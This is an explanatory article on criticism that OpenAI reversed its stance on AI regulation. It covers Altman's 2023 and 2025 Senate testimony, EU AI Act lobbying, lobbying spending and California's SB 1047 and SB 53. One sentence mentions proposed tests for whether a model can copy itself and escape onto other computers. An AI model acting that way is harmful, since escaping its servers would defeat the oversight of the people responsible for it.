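# Criticism of OpenAI's change of position on AI regulation

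## What OpenAI asked for in 2023, and what it told the EU

Critics accuse OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, of reversing its position on AI regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that making developers get government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Critics also say the company worked against binding rules that legislators had drafted, including the European Union's AI Act and a California bill, SB 1047.

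Altman co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, while he was running the startup accelerator Y Combinator. By 2023 it had a for-profit arm, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described the arm as majority-owned by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns so high that a profit motive remained. OpenAI's main products were the GPT series of language models, the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Its newest model, GPT-4, had come out in March 2023 and was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

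Four terms recur in the dispute. Licensing means that a developer needs a government licence to build or release models above some threshold, and that the government can withdraw it. Licensing is one form of prior approval (or pre-approval), which covers any rule that bars a model's release until the government consents. Mandatory evaluation can be much weaker, because the law requires tests before release but may let the company decide whether to release the model, whatever the results. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so a company can ask for it along with strict federal rules or with hardly any.

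### The Senate testimony of May 2023

Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticised the industry's claims. The mood was friendly. Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

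The official transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing. He gave a firmer answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would enact if they were king or queen for a day.

Altman first asked for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Second, he asked for safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He described these as "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". Third, he asked for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who could say whether a model met the standards.

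Senator Lindsey Graham had already asked Altman whether these tools should need a licence. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham also asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman said that should clearly be among its powers.

Together, these proposals amount to a strong form of prior approval. A model that failed the tests would stay off the market, and a developer that ignored the agency would lose the right to operate. Altman also went further than the other company's witness, Montgomery, who told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed. Later, when he rejected a proposed six-month pause on training more powerful models, Altman said that what mattered was audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training, which is an earlier stage than release. Critics are therefore fair to quote the hearing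 as a call for strong regulation, but they often leave out which models he had in mind.

### Which models the licence was for

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover something as vast as AI. Altman answered that the scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and "not for what these models are capable of today". He said that reaching that point might take a long time.

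Senator Jon Ossoff then asked where the line should fall. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that regulators could move as algorithms improved, but he preferred to define the line by what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman gave the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He said startups, researchers and open-source projects working below the line should face a lighter framework. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman was already worried that it could slow American industry so much that China or someone else would pull ahead. He also warned that it could impose requirements on small firms that only a company like OpenAI could handle.

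Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made the argument at greater length in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities may grow each year.

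In a section on what was out of scope, however, they wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that society's usual approaches to such risks seemed appropriate.

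This narrows the 2023 request a lot. OpenAI was asking for a licence on models that did not exist yet, and for roughly ordinary treatment of the ones it was selling. It follows that opposing a rule on current models in 2023 did not, strictly, contradict the testimony. But the defence has a weak spot, since the company never said where the threshold was. Without a number or a test, no outsider could tell when the request fell due, and OpenAI could go on placing the line just ahead of its latest release. (Altman's two examples for Ossoff come closest to a test, and he gave them reluctantly, after asking to follow up in writing instead.)

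In a follow-up to the hearing on 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023) told the senators that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared them to the licences common in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. The wording is a little softer than in the hearing. Licensees "could be required" to carry out risk assessments before deployment, which is a weaker requirement than a test that a model has to pass. Altman left open how to define the models and how to spare smaller firms.

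### What OpenAI told the EU

Two days before those answers, TIME magazine had published a story about OpenAI's dealings in Brussels. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk and places its strictest requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. General-purpose AI was hard to classify. GPT-3, the model line that led to ChatGPT, could write a poem or screen job applicants, and legislators had to decide whether the maker of such a system should face high-risk requirements because of how a customer might use it.

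*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs what the company said from documents that TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. An official with direct knowledge of the contacts complained to TIME that OpenAI had not said what good regulation should look like.

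In September 2022 OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper to the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. OpenAI wrote that its own tools and practices already reflected many of the Act's themes, such as monitoring for misuse and releasing new products in stages under tight restrictions, and it asked for changes to the Act. Most of these requests had a counterpart in the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

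| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 | Earlier wording to that effect gone; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material |
| Removal of an amendment giving high-risk status to systems whose text or images people could mistake for authentic human work | No such amendment |
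| Exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | An exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions or have no material effect on them |
| Permission to update systems quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first | No outcome reported by Perrigo |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. That is mostly true of the Act's text, but it is less clear that OpenAI was the cause. Microsoft and Google, both much larger than OpenAI, had lobbied for the same thing, arguing that the strictest duties belonged to companies that put AI to a risky use. The US government took a similar position. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reproduces an informal memo in which American officials warned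 that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on every general-purpose provider would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible.

The final Act still covered general-purpose models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes separate obligations for these models and a narrower class of especially capable ones. That layered design is closer to what Altman had described to Ossoff than blanket high-risk status would have been.

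In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, Altman made things worse for the company by telling reporters in London that it might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. Later that month he withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed in Europe and now publishes the summaries of training data that the Act requires.

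OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for the white paper, that the draft it commented on had since changed substantially, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. These statements do not contradict the contents of the documents. The invitation to comment is a fair answer to any suggestion of secret lobbying, but it does not change what OpenAI asked for.

OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman testified, so it cannot be evidence that the company later changed its mind. If it counts against OpenAI, it is because it suggests that the company's words and conduct differed from the beginning. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the company asks politicians for regulation and boasts of its safety measures, then refuses when someone proposes to make those measures a legal minimum.

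Leufer has a point, but the limits Altman put on his own proposal weaken it. GPT-3 was less capable than GPT-4, and Altman told Hirono that licensing was not meant even for the models of May 2023. The two positions agree on labeling AI-generated content, a duty that the white paper accepted and Altman endorsed at the hearing. His enthusiasm in the same hearing for independent audits and published test results for models already on sale is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's efforts in 2022 to keep its existing systems out of the category for which European law would have required transparency and oversight. OpenAI had reasons to avoid high-risk status, which brought a whole package of duties designed for particular uses, but the senators heard little about those reasons.

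### The opposite complaint

Other critics in 2023 did not doubt that Altman wanted licensing, but feared it would lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Marcus raised this concern with Welch at the hearing, warning of a regime that does little except "keep out the little players" because only big companies can bear the cost. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

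Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models already tends towards monopoly, because training a frontier model costs a great deal and running it costs comparatively little. A licence adds another fixed cost, which the market leader, as OpenAI was in mid-2023, can spread over more customers than a new entrant can. Vipra and Korinek list strategic lobbying and growing regulatory capture among the dangers of such a market. But they also think the leading producers should be regulated more because of this concentration, somewhat like public utilities, since competition will not discipline them.

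OpenAI answered that the threshold would leave small developers alone. That helps startups that want to stay small, but does much less for those that want to exceed it and compete with OpenAI at the frontier, which are the rivals an incumbent has most reason to fear.

It is hard to maintain both that OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal was a self-serving attempt at regulatory capture and that dropping it was a hypocritical betrayal of the public. If a licence would have sheltered OpenAI from competitors, the company gave up something valuable when it stopped asking for one, and critics who feared capture should have been pleased. If a licence would mainly have been a burden, Altman was arguing against his company's commercial interest in 2023, so he lacked the motive that the capture complaint attributes to him. There is some middle ground, because a rule can cost OpenAI money and cost its rivals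 more.

A narrower accusation avoids this problem, namely that OpenAI supports rules while they are distant and unwritten but resists them once there is a text. The EU episode is consistent with that, but equally consistent with an honest belief that the early drafts targeted the wrong systems, and one case cannot settle which it was. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had seen the pattern in other industries, whose representatives told the committee they favoured rules, "but not those rules". He said he sensed that these witnesses were different.

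## The May 2025 Senate testimony and The OpenAI Files

OpenAI's proposals had changed before Altman went back to the Senate. After taking office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, and OpenAI sent its suggestions to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 13 March. These suggestions are a better guide to what OpenAI wanted that spring than Altman's answers to senators, because the company chose the topics and the wording.

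### A voluntary partnership and relief from state laws

In the submission's first chapter, "Preemption", Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a federal partnership that AI companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body for AI models. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get secure federal sites for testing, classified intelligence about threats and an easier route to government contracts. The partnership would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against national security risks.

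Companies that took part would also receive protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example. He counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year and warned that this patchwork could slow innovation. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

This proposal is narrower than a demand to preempt every state AI law, although the chapter opens by promising relief from all 781 bills. It is still far from the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023. Under the 2025 plan, the Commerce Department could not block the release of any model, and companies could choose not to participate. Lehane wrote that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. But the preemption chapter sets no penalty for breaking a standard,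 and it would remove some of the state liability that might have served as a penalty.

A patchwork of conflicting state laws is expensive to follow, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for a single, simpler set of national rules. That does not explain why the rules should be voluntary. A federal licence that overrode state law would also solve the problem, and OpenAI had asked for a federal licence two years earlier.

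The submission also weakens the best defence of OpenAI's consistency, which is that Altman wanted licences only for future models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lehane wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence" and that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. If OpenAI believed this, the models Altman had wanted to license were getting close. The company could reply that they had not arrived yet, but the preemption chapter has no mandatory scheme for them at any threshold.

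The argument relied heavily on competition with China. Lehane wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so Chinese developers gain from every burden a state imposes. His main evidence that the race was close was DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that he judged to be at best on par with several American ones. Fortune (2025) noted how often the proposals invoked China and summarized them as suggesting that China would take the lead if OpenAI did not get its way. Altman had raised the same worry with Senator Welch in 2023 as a danger to avoid in designing the agency, but by 2025 it had become a reason not to have one.

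### Lobbying spending

OpenAI was also spending much more on lobbying in Washington. It first lobbied the federal government in 2023, spending $260,000 that year and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that OpenAI's spending rose by almost 70% in 2025, to nearly $3 million.

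OpenAI's lobbying spending kept growing in 2026. The company spent $1 million in the first quarter, its highest quarterly total until then, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026). Golem gives a total of $2.22 million for the two quarters, nearly double that of the first half of 2025. For the third quarter, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives only a combined figure of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

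These are still modest sums for a large technology company. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, about nine times as much as OpenAI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, slightly more than OpenAI. The figures exclude state lobbying and election spending.

OpenAI's lobbying disclosures do not show what policies the company wanted, though critics often treat its spending as evidence of this. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, writes that OpenAI spent $1.02 million in early 2026 lobbying Congress "to stymie regulation". OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), its filing for the last quarter of 2025, records $890,000 in expenses and four lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments. The entries under "specific lobbying issues", such as "Artificial intelligence",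 "copyright" and "cybersecurity", do not identify any bill or position, so a company lobbying for a licensing agency could have filed the same form. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, a campaigner at the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight.

### The hearing of 8 May 2025

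Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee eight weeks after the White House submission. The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", and the other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by praising the light regulation of the early internet and blaming European rules for Europe's slower growth. He criticised President Biden's executive order on AI for laying the groundwork for audits and risk assessments, both of which Altman had asked Congress for in 2023.

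Lima-Strong (2025) published the exchanges in *Transcript*. Early on, Altman told Senator Tim Sheehy that "of course there need to be some guardrails", but he wanted clear rules and an approach like the one America had taken to the internet. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked each witness to answer yes or no on whether NIST, the US standards agency, needed to set standards for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

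In 2023 Altman had gone further than IBM's witness in calling for regulation. In 2025 he was the least keen of the four executives on a milder proposal, which involved technical standards adopted by NIST rather than licences. Cantwell compared these standards to the technical protocols that let the internet grow, and Smith explained that industry usually drafts such standards before NIST adopts them.

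Altman responded more warmly to Senator Amy Klobuchar, who described a bill to set basic guardrails for the riskiest non-defence uses of AI. She asked him whether a risk-based approach was the best way to do this without stifling innovation, and he agreed that it made a lot of sense. His answer is compatible with his 2023 position, which also reserved the strictest treatment for the most dangerous systems. But it commits him to very little, because a risk-based law can require anything from a published notice to a licence.

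Cruz spoke next, saying that "standards" was often a code word for regulation and that California's SB 1047 would have created something like a DMV (the state's vehicle licensing office) for AI models. He called the bill "overwhelmingly defeated", though the legislature had passed it and the governor vetoed it. He then asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

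"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

He explained that AI systems need computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that American companies could fall behind if rules held them back on any of these. He mentioned limits on training data and the need to make chips in the United States, and said people would choose a better foreign product if American companies could not build what they wanted. These arguments concern copyright, factories and competition in general, and have little bearing on whether a regulator should test a finished model for, say, its ability to help make a biological weapon. He added that he was nervous about standards "being set too early", but did not mind a government body adopting standards that the industry had worked out.

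Altman gave a more concrete example when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI's product announcements had become an in-joke because they so often included a note that the product was not available in the EU, where there was a "long process before a model can go out". Being months behind, he said, was painful for users. Such delays are a real drawback and the best evidence he offered against prior approval. They are weak evidence about the AI Act, however, because its duties for general-purpose models did not start to apply until August 2025. Other European rules, or OpenAI's caution about them, must account for most of the delays he had in mind.

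### What changed between the two hearings

Altman's main requests from May 2023 can be set beside his answers two years later.

| Request in May 2023 | Answer in May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that licenses the most capable models and can revoke the licence | A "heavy-handed" prior-approval process would be "disastrous" | Reversed in substance; Cruz did not ask about a licence limited to future models |
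| Tests that a model must pass before release | The same answer covers tests that can block a release | Reversed for those tests; Cruz did not ask about tests without a veto |
| Audits by independent experts | Outside testing is a "critical part" of OpenAI's process | Unclear, since the question was about voluntary evaluation |
| Government safety standards | NIST is not needed but can help; industry should work out standards first | Softened |

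Altman gave the audit answer to Senator John Hickenlooper, a supporter of technical standards for AI. Hickenlooper asked whether independent evaluations, performed by qualified people and "done voluntarily", could help validate a company's own tests. Altman praised outside testers and said they had found things that OpenAI had missed. Because the question was about voluntary evaluations, he could avoid saying whether he still thought the law should require them.

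Some critics outraged by the word "disastrous" overlook how Cruz worded his question about licensing. He described the process as heavy-handed, which almost anyone would object to, and tied it to the EU and to losing a race with China. A person could support a light licence for a handful of extremely capable models and still give Altman's answer without contradicting himself.

But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman knew he had once asked for one. He could have said he opposed the European approach but still favoured approval for the most dangerous future systems. In 2023 he had made such distinctions with little prompting. This time he accepted the chairman's description and elaborated on the harm.

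The next senator, Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, gave Altman a chance to correct any misunderstanding. Schatz said he did not think anybody on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval, and asked whether self-regulation was sufficient for now. Altman said it was not, and that "some policy is good". He said that, having "learned more about how the world works", he was now more afraid of policy going too far and doing real damage. He did not mention a licence, a threshold or a future agency.

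That remark suggests that Cruz's wording does not explain the whole difference, because Altman was saying that he had become more afraid of regulation. He did not say what he had learned, which makes the explanation difficult to assess. He could have meant Europe, a closer race with China, or dealing with regulators as head of a much bigger company (he told the committee that ChatGPT now had more than 500 million weekly users). He could have changed his mind honestly for any of these reasons, but the change makes his 2023 testimony a poor guide to what OpenAI would support once regulation became a practical possibility.

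Altman also told Schatz that people want products that are generally safe, and that when they board an aeroplane they don't think about doing the safety testing themselves. The comparison was odd, since passengers can be relaxed partly because regulators must certify an aircraft before an airline may fly it. In his written answers to senators in June 2023, Altman had used air travel as an example of an industry where licensing is common.

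A less flattering explanation is that Altman told each committee what it wanted to hear. The senators in 2023 wanted a regulator, while the chairman in 2025, Cruz, wanted someone to agree that regulation would make the US lose the AI race. Altman's tone suited both hearings. This is less likely to be the full story because OpenAI had already set out the voluntary approach in its White House submission before Cruz questioned him. But that submission went to Trump's officials, who also wanted less regulation.

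### How commentators read it

The Washington Post treated Altman's answer to Cruz as a striking reversal, contrasting it with his first recommendation in 2023, a licensing agency. Lima-Strong likewise described a notable shift in posture by Altman and other industry leaders, and wrote that Altman "repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation". His general point is right, but he overstates one answer when he writes that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before releasing them. Cruz had asked about government approval, which is a much stronger rule than requiring companies to test their own products. Altman may dislike both, but his answer to Cruz covers only government approval.

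Other criticism concerned the race with China, which was cited in both the submission and the hearing as a reason for light regulation. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that countries drop safety rules because they fear a rival will gain an advantage, and the rival does the same, so everyone ends up less secure. He adds that a lead in AI is too short-lived to justify dropping the rules, since capabilities spread within months, and that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty.

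Altman half agreed with the point about short leads. When Cruz asked how far ahead America was, Altman said it was hard to tell but "not a huge amount of time". Abiri thinks a lead that small is not worth giving up lasting protections for, but Altman drew the opposite conclusion. If the lead is only a few months, waiting a few months for approval could use it up, and Altman thinks users who move to a foreign product may not come back. The disagreement is partly about how long approval would take, and neither the submission nor Altman's answer to Cruz gave an estimate. A two-week safety test would do far less damage to American competitiveness than a six-month review, and Altman's objection depends on approval taking closer to six months.

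### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, six weeks after the hearing, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a large online collection of complaints about how OpenAI is run. Most of its material was already public, such as press reports, legal documents, company statements and open letters from former employees. The collection is useful because it puts this material in one place, where readers can compare one promise with another.

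The OpenAI Files covers four areas. The first is OpenAI's plans to restructure by loosening the nonprofit's control and the cap on investors' returns. The second is the chief executive's integrity, including senior colleagues' complaints and the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023, when the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The third is transparency and safety, including rushed safety testing and exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity if they criticised the company. The fourth is conflicts of interest, including Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

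Lobbying is a minor subject in The OpenAI Files, which include no new documents about it. The White House submission and the EU white paper that TIME obtained are better sources on what OpenAI asked of legislators.

The Files bear on the charge of reversal only indirectly, by recording other commitments that OpenAI dropped or weakened. The closest parallel is the profit cap, which OpenAI adopted as a public assurance that the mission would come before investors, then sought to remove when it needed more capital. If the company treated that assurance as negotiable, it is a little easier to believe that it treated its support for licensing the same way. But this is evidence about character and can't establish why Altman changed his mind about regulation. A company may restructure because it needs money and oppose prior approval because it sincerely thinks the policy is a bad idea.

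The two groups are also campaigners, and they selected the material to argue for tighter oversight of OpenAI. The company did not publish a rebuttal. Little can be concluded from this, since much of the collection repeats reports that OpenAI had already had the chance to answer, but it meant that the groups' account was the only full one available.

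## Two California bills: SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025

Nobody can tell how much a witness's general support for regulation means until there is a particular law to accept or refuse. In California, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 in 2024 and a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. Both bills had definitions, duties and penalties and would have bound OpenAI, so the company's response to them is better evidence of its position than Altman's answers to senators.

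### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount of computing. The bill covered any company doing business in California, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters out of the state.

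The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, also summarises SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. The developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, a first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it.

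Cruz's comparison with a DMV was wrong because SB 1047 did not require a licence. It required developers to test their models, with penalties attached, but they did not need the state's permission to release them. That is less than Altman had asked for in 2023. The bill also set its threshold by computing power, the measure he had called easiest when Senator Ossoff asked him.

### OpenAI's objection and the replies

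OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August 2024, shortly before the final votes. In a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon supported the aim of deploying frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the knowledge to handle them, and that state bodies would compete with those agencies for scarce experts. He warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

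Kwon did not argue that the bill covered models too weak to need regulation, the objection that would have been most consistent with Altman's testimony.

Wiener replied the same day that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and the new board only on the grounds that they were state bodies, and he did not call any of the tests, audits or shutdown duties unworkable. But Wiener went too far in treating this silence as an apparent admission that the bill's core duties were reasonable.

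The rest of his statement is in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law. He called the threat of departures a "tired argument", because companies that left would still have to comply if they did business in the state. Wiener's reply addresses only half of Lofgren's warning, since a company could still withhold its models from Californians. But it would then lose its customers in what OpenAI later described as the world's fourth-largest economy.

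Kwon wrote that federal lawmakers had presented a series of bills to regulate frontier models, and gave as his example the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had endorsed. But he described that bill as giving congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, and the other two he listed as widening access to research computing and improving AI education. Nothing in his descriptions would require OpenAI to test a model or bar it from releasing a dangerous one.

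The next day, two former OpenAI employees attacked this gap in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Newsom and the legislature's leaders (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). William Saunders had been on the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on the policy staff, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They called the federal efforts OpenAI cited "woefully inadequate" and wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

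Their best argument was that OpenAI had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly have made developers show the public that they were keeping those promises, and face consequences if they weren't. A company could honestly make a promise and still oppose a law requiring the same thing, because it feared being punished for an imperfect effort. A first fine could have been $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing. But Kwon did not make that argument in his letter either.

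OpenAI answered that its former employees had mischaracterised its position. It had a point, because it had asked for federal regulation in 2023 and Kwon was asking for it again. But OpenAI did not say in its answer what that regulation would require.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns about SB 1047, asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. They disliked some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but they criticized OpenAI for not trying to fix the bill. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, but he proposed no amendments in his letter.

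The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI had wanted this result, but Newsom's reasons were mostly different from its own. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The second objection would apply equally to the threshold in Altman's 2023 proposal. Newsom shared the worry about innovation, but he expressly rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

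### SB 53 and the request for equivalence

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. SB 53 dropped most of what the industry had opposed in SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

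| | Altman's request, May 2023 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, law 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A licence that the agency can revoke | None, but a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | None |
| Tests | Tests that a model must pass before release | The developer assesses the model for critical harm | The developer follows its own published framework and summarises the results |
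| Independent audits | Yes | Yes | In an earlier draft, from 2030; legislators removed them |
| Main penalty | Loss of the licence | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |

On 11 August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom for a different way to comply. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with its state requirements if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had done both. Lehane also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that many people blame for the state's housing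 shortage. He did not mention SB 53 by name.

Under this proposal, a company could have signed the EU code, broken it and still counted as compliant in California, which would have had to leave any enforcement to Brussels. The code also lacked the main feature of SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained that signatories have to write safety frameworks and model reports but need not publish them in full. An agreement with CAISI was weaker still, because such agreements were voluntary and CAISI had no regulatory power to act on a bad test result.

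Lehane argued that federal and European bodies can do testing that a state cannot, including tests that need access to sensitive information. That is plausible, but SB 53 did not set up any state testing that would duplicate theirs. He also asked California to protect startups from rules that suit large companies, but the bill's main duties already applied only to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and legislators raised that threshold to $500 million in September. Most importantly, he did not name a federal law that would do what SB 53 did.

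Accepting other rules in place of California's was not a bad idea in itself, and the final bill allows it to a limited extent. Its section on incident reporting lets the state's emergency services office accept federal rules if they are at least as strict, a condition Lehane's proposal lacked.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The accusation would have had little legal force in California if a signature had been enough to comply with the law.

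### Whether OpenAI supported the bill

When OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, it presented itself as a public supporter of SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the company lobbied against the bill in 2025. The public record from that year doesn't fit either description very well.

The Assembly committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September lists Anthropic among the bill's registered supporters and does not list OpenAI on either side. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and OpenAI then said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonisation with the federal government. Tech Policy Press noted that OpenAI had not openly championed the bill, while the United States Studies Centre described "soft support" from OpenAI and Meta. The news report *Gavin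 Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), however, called the signing the end of a "lobbying battle" with big technology companies, naming OpenAI and Meta.

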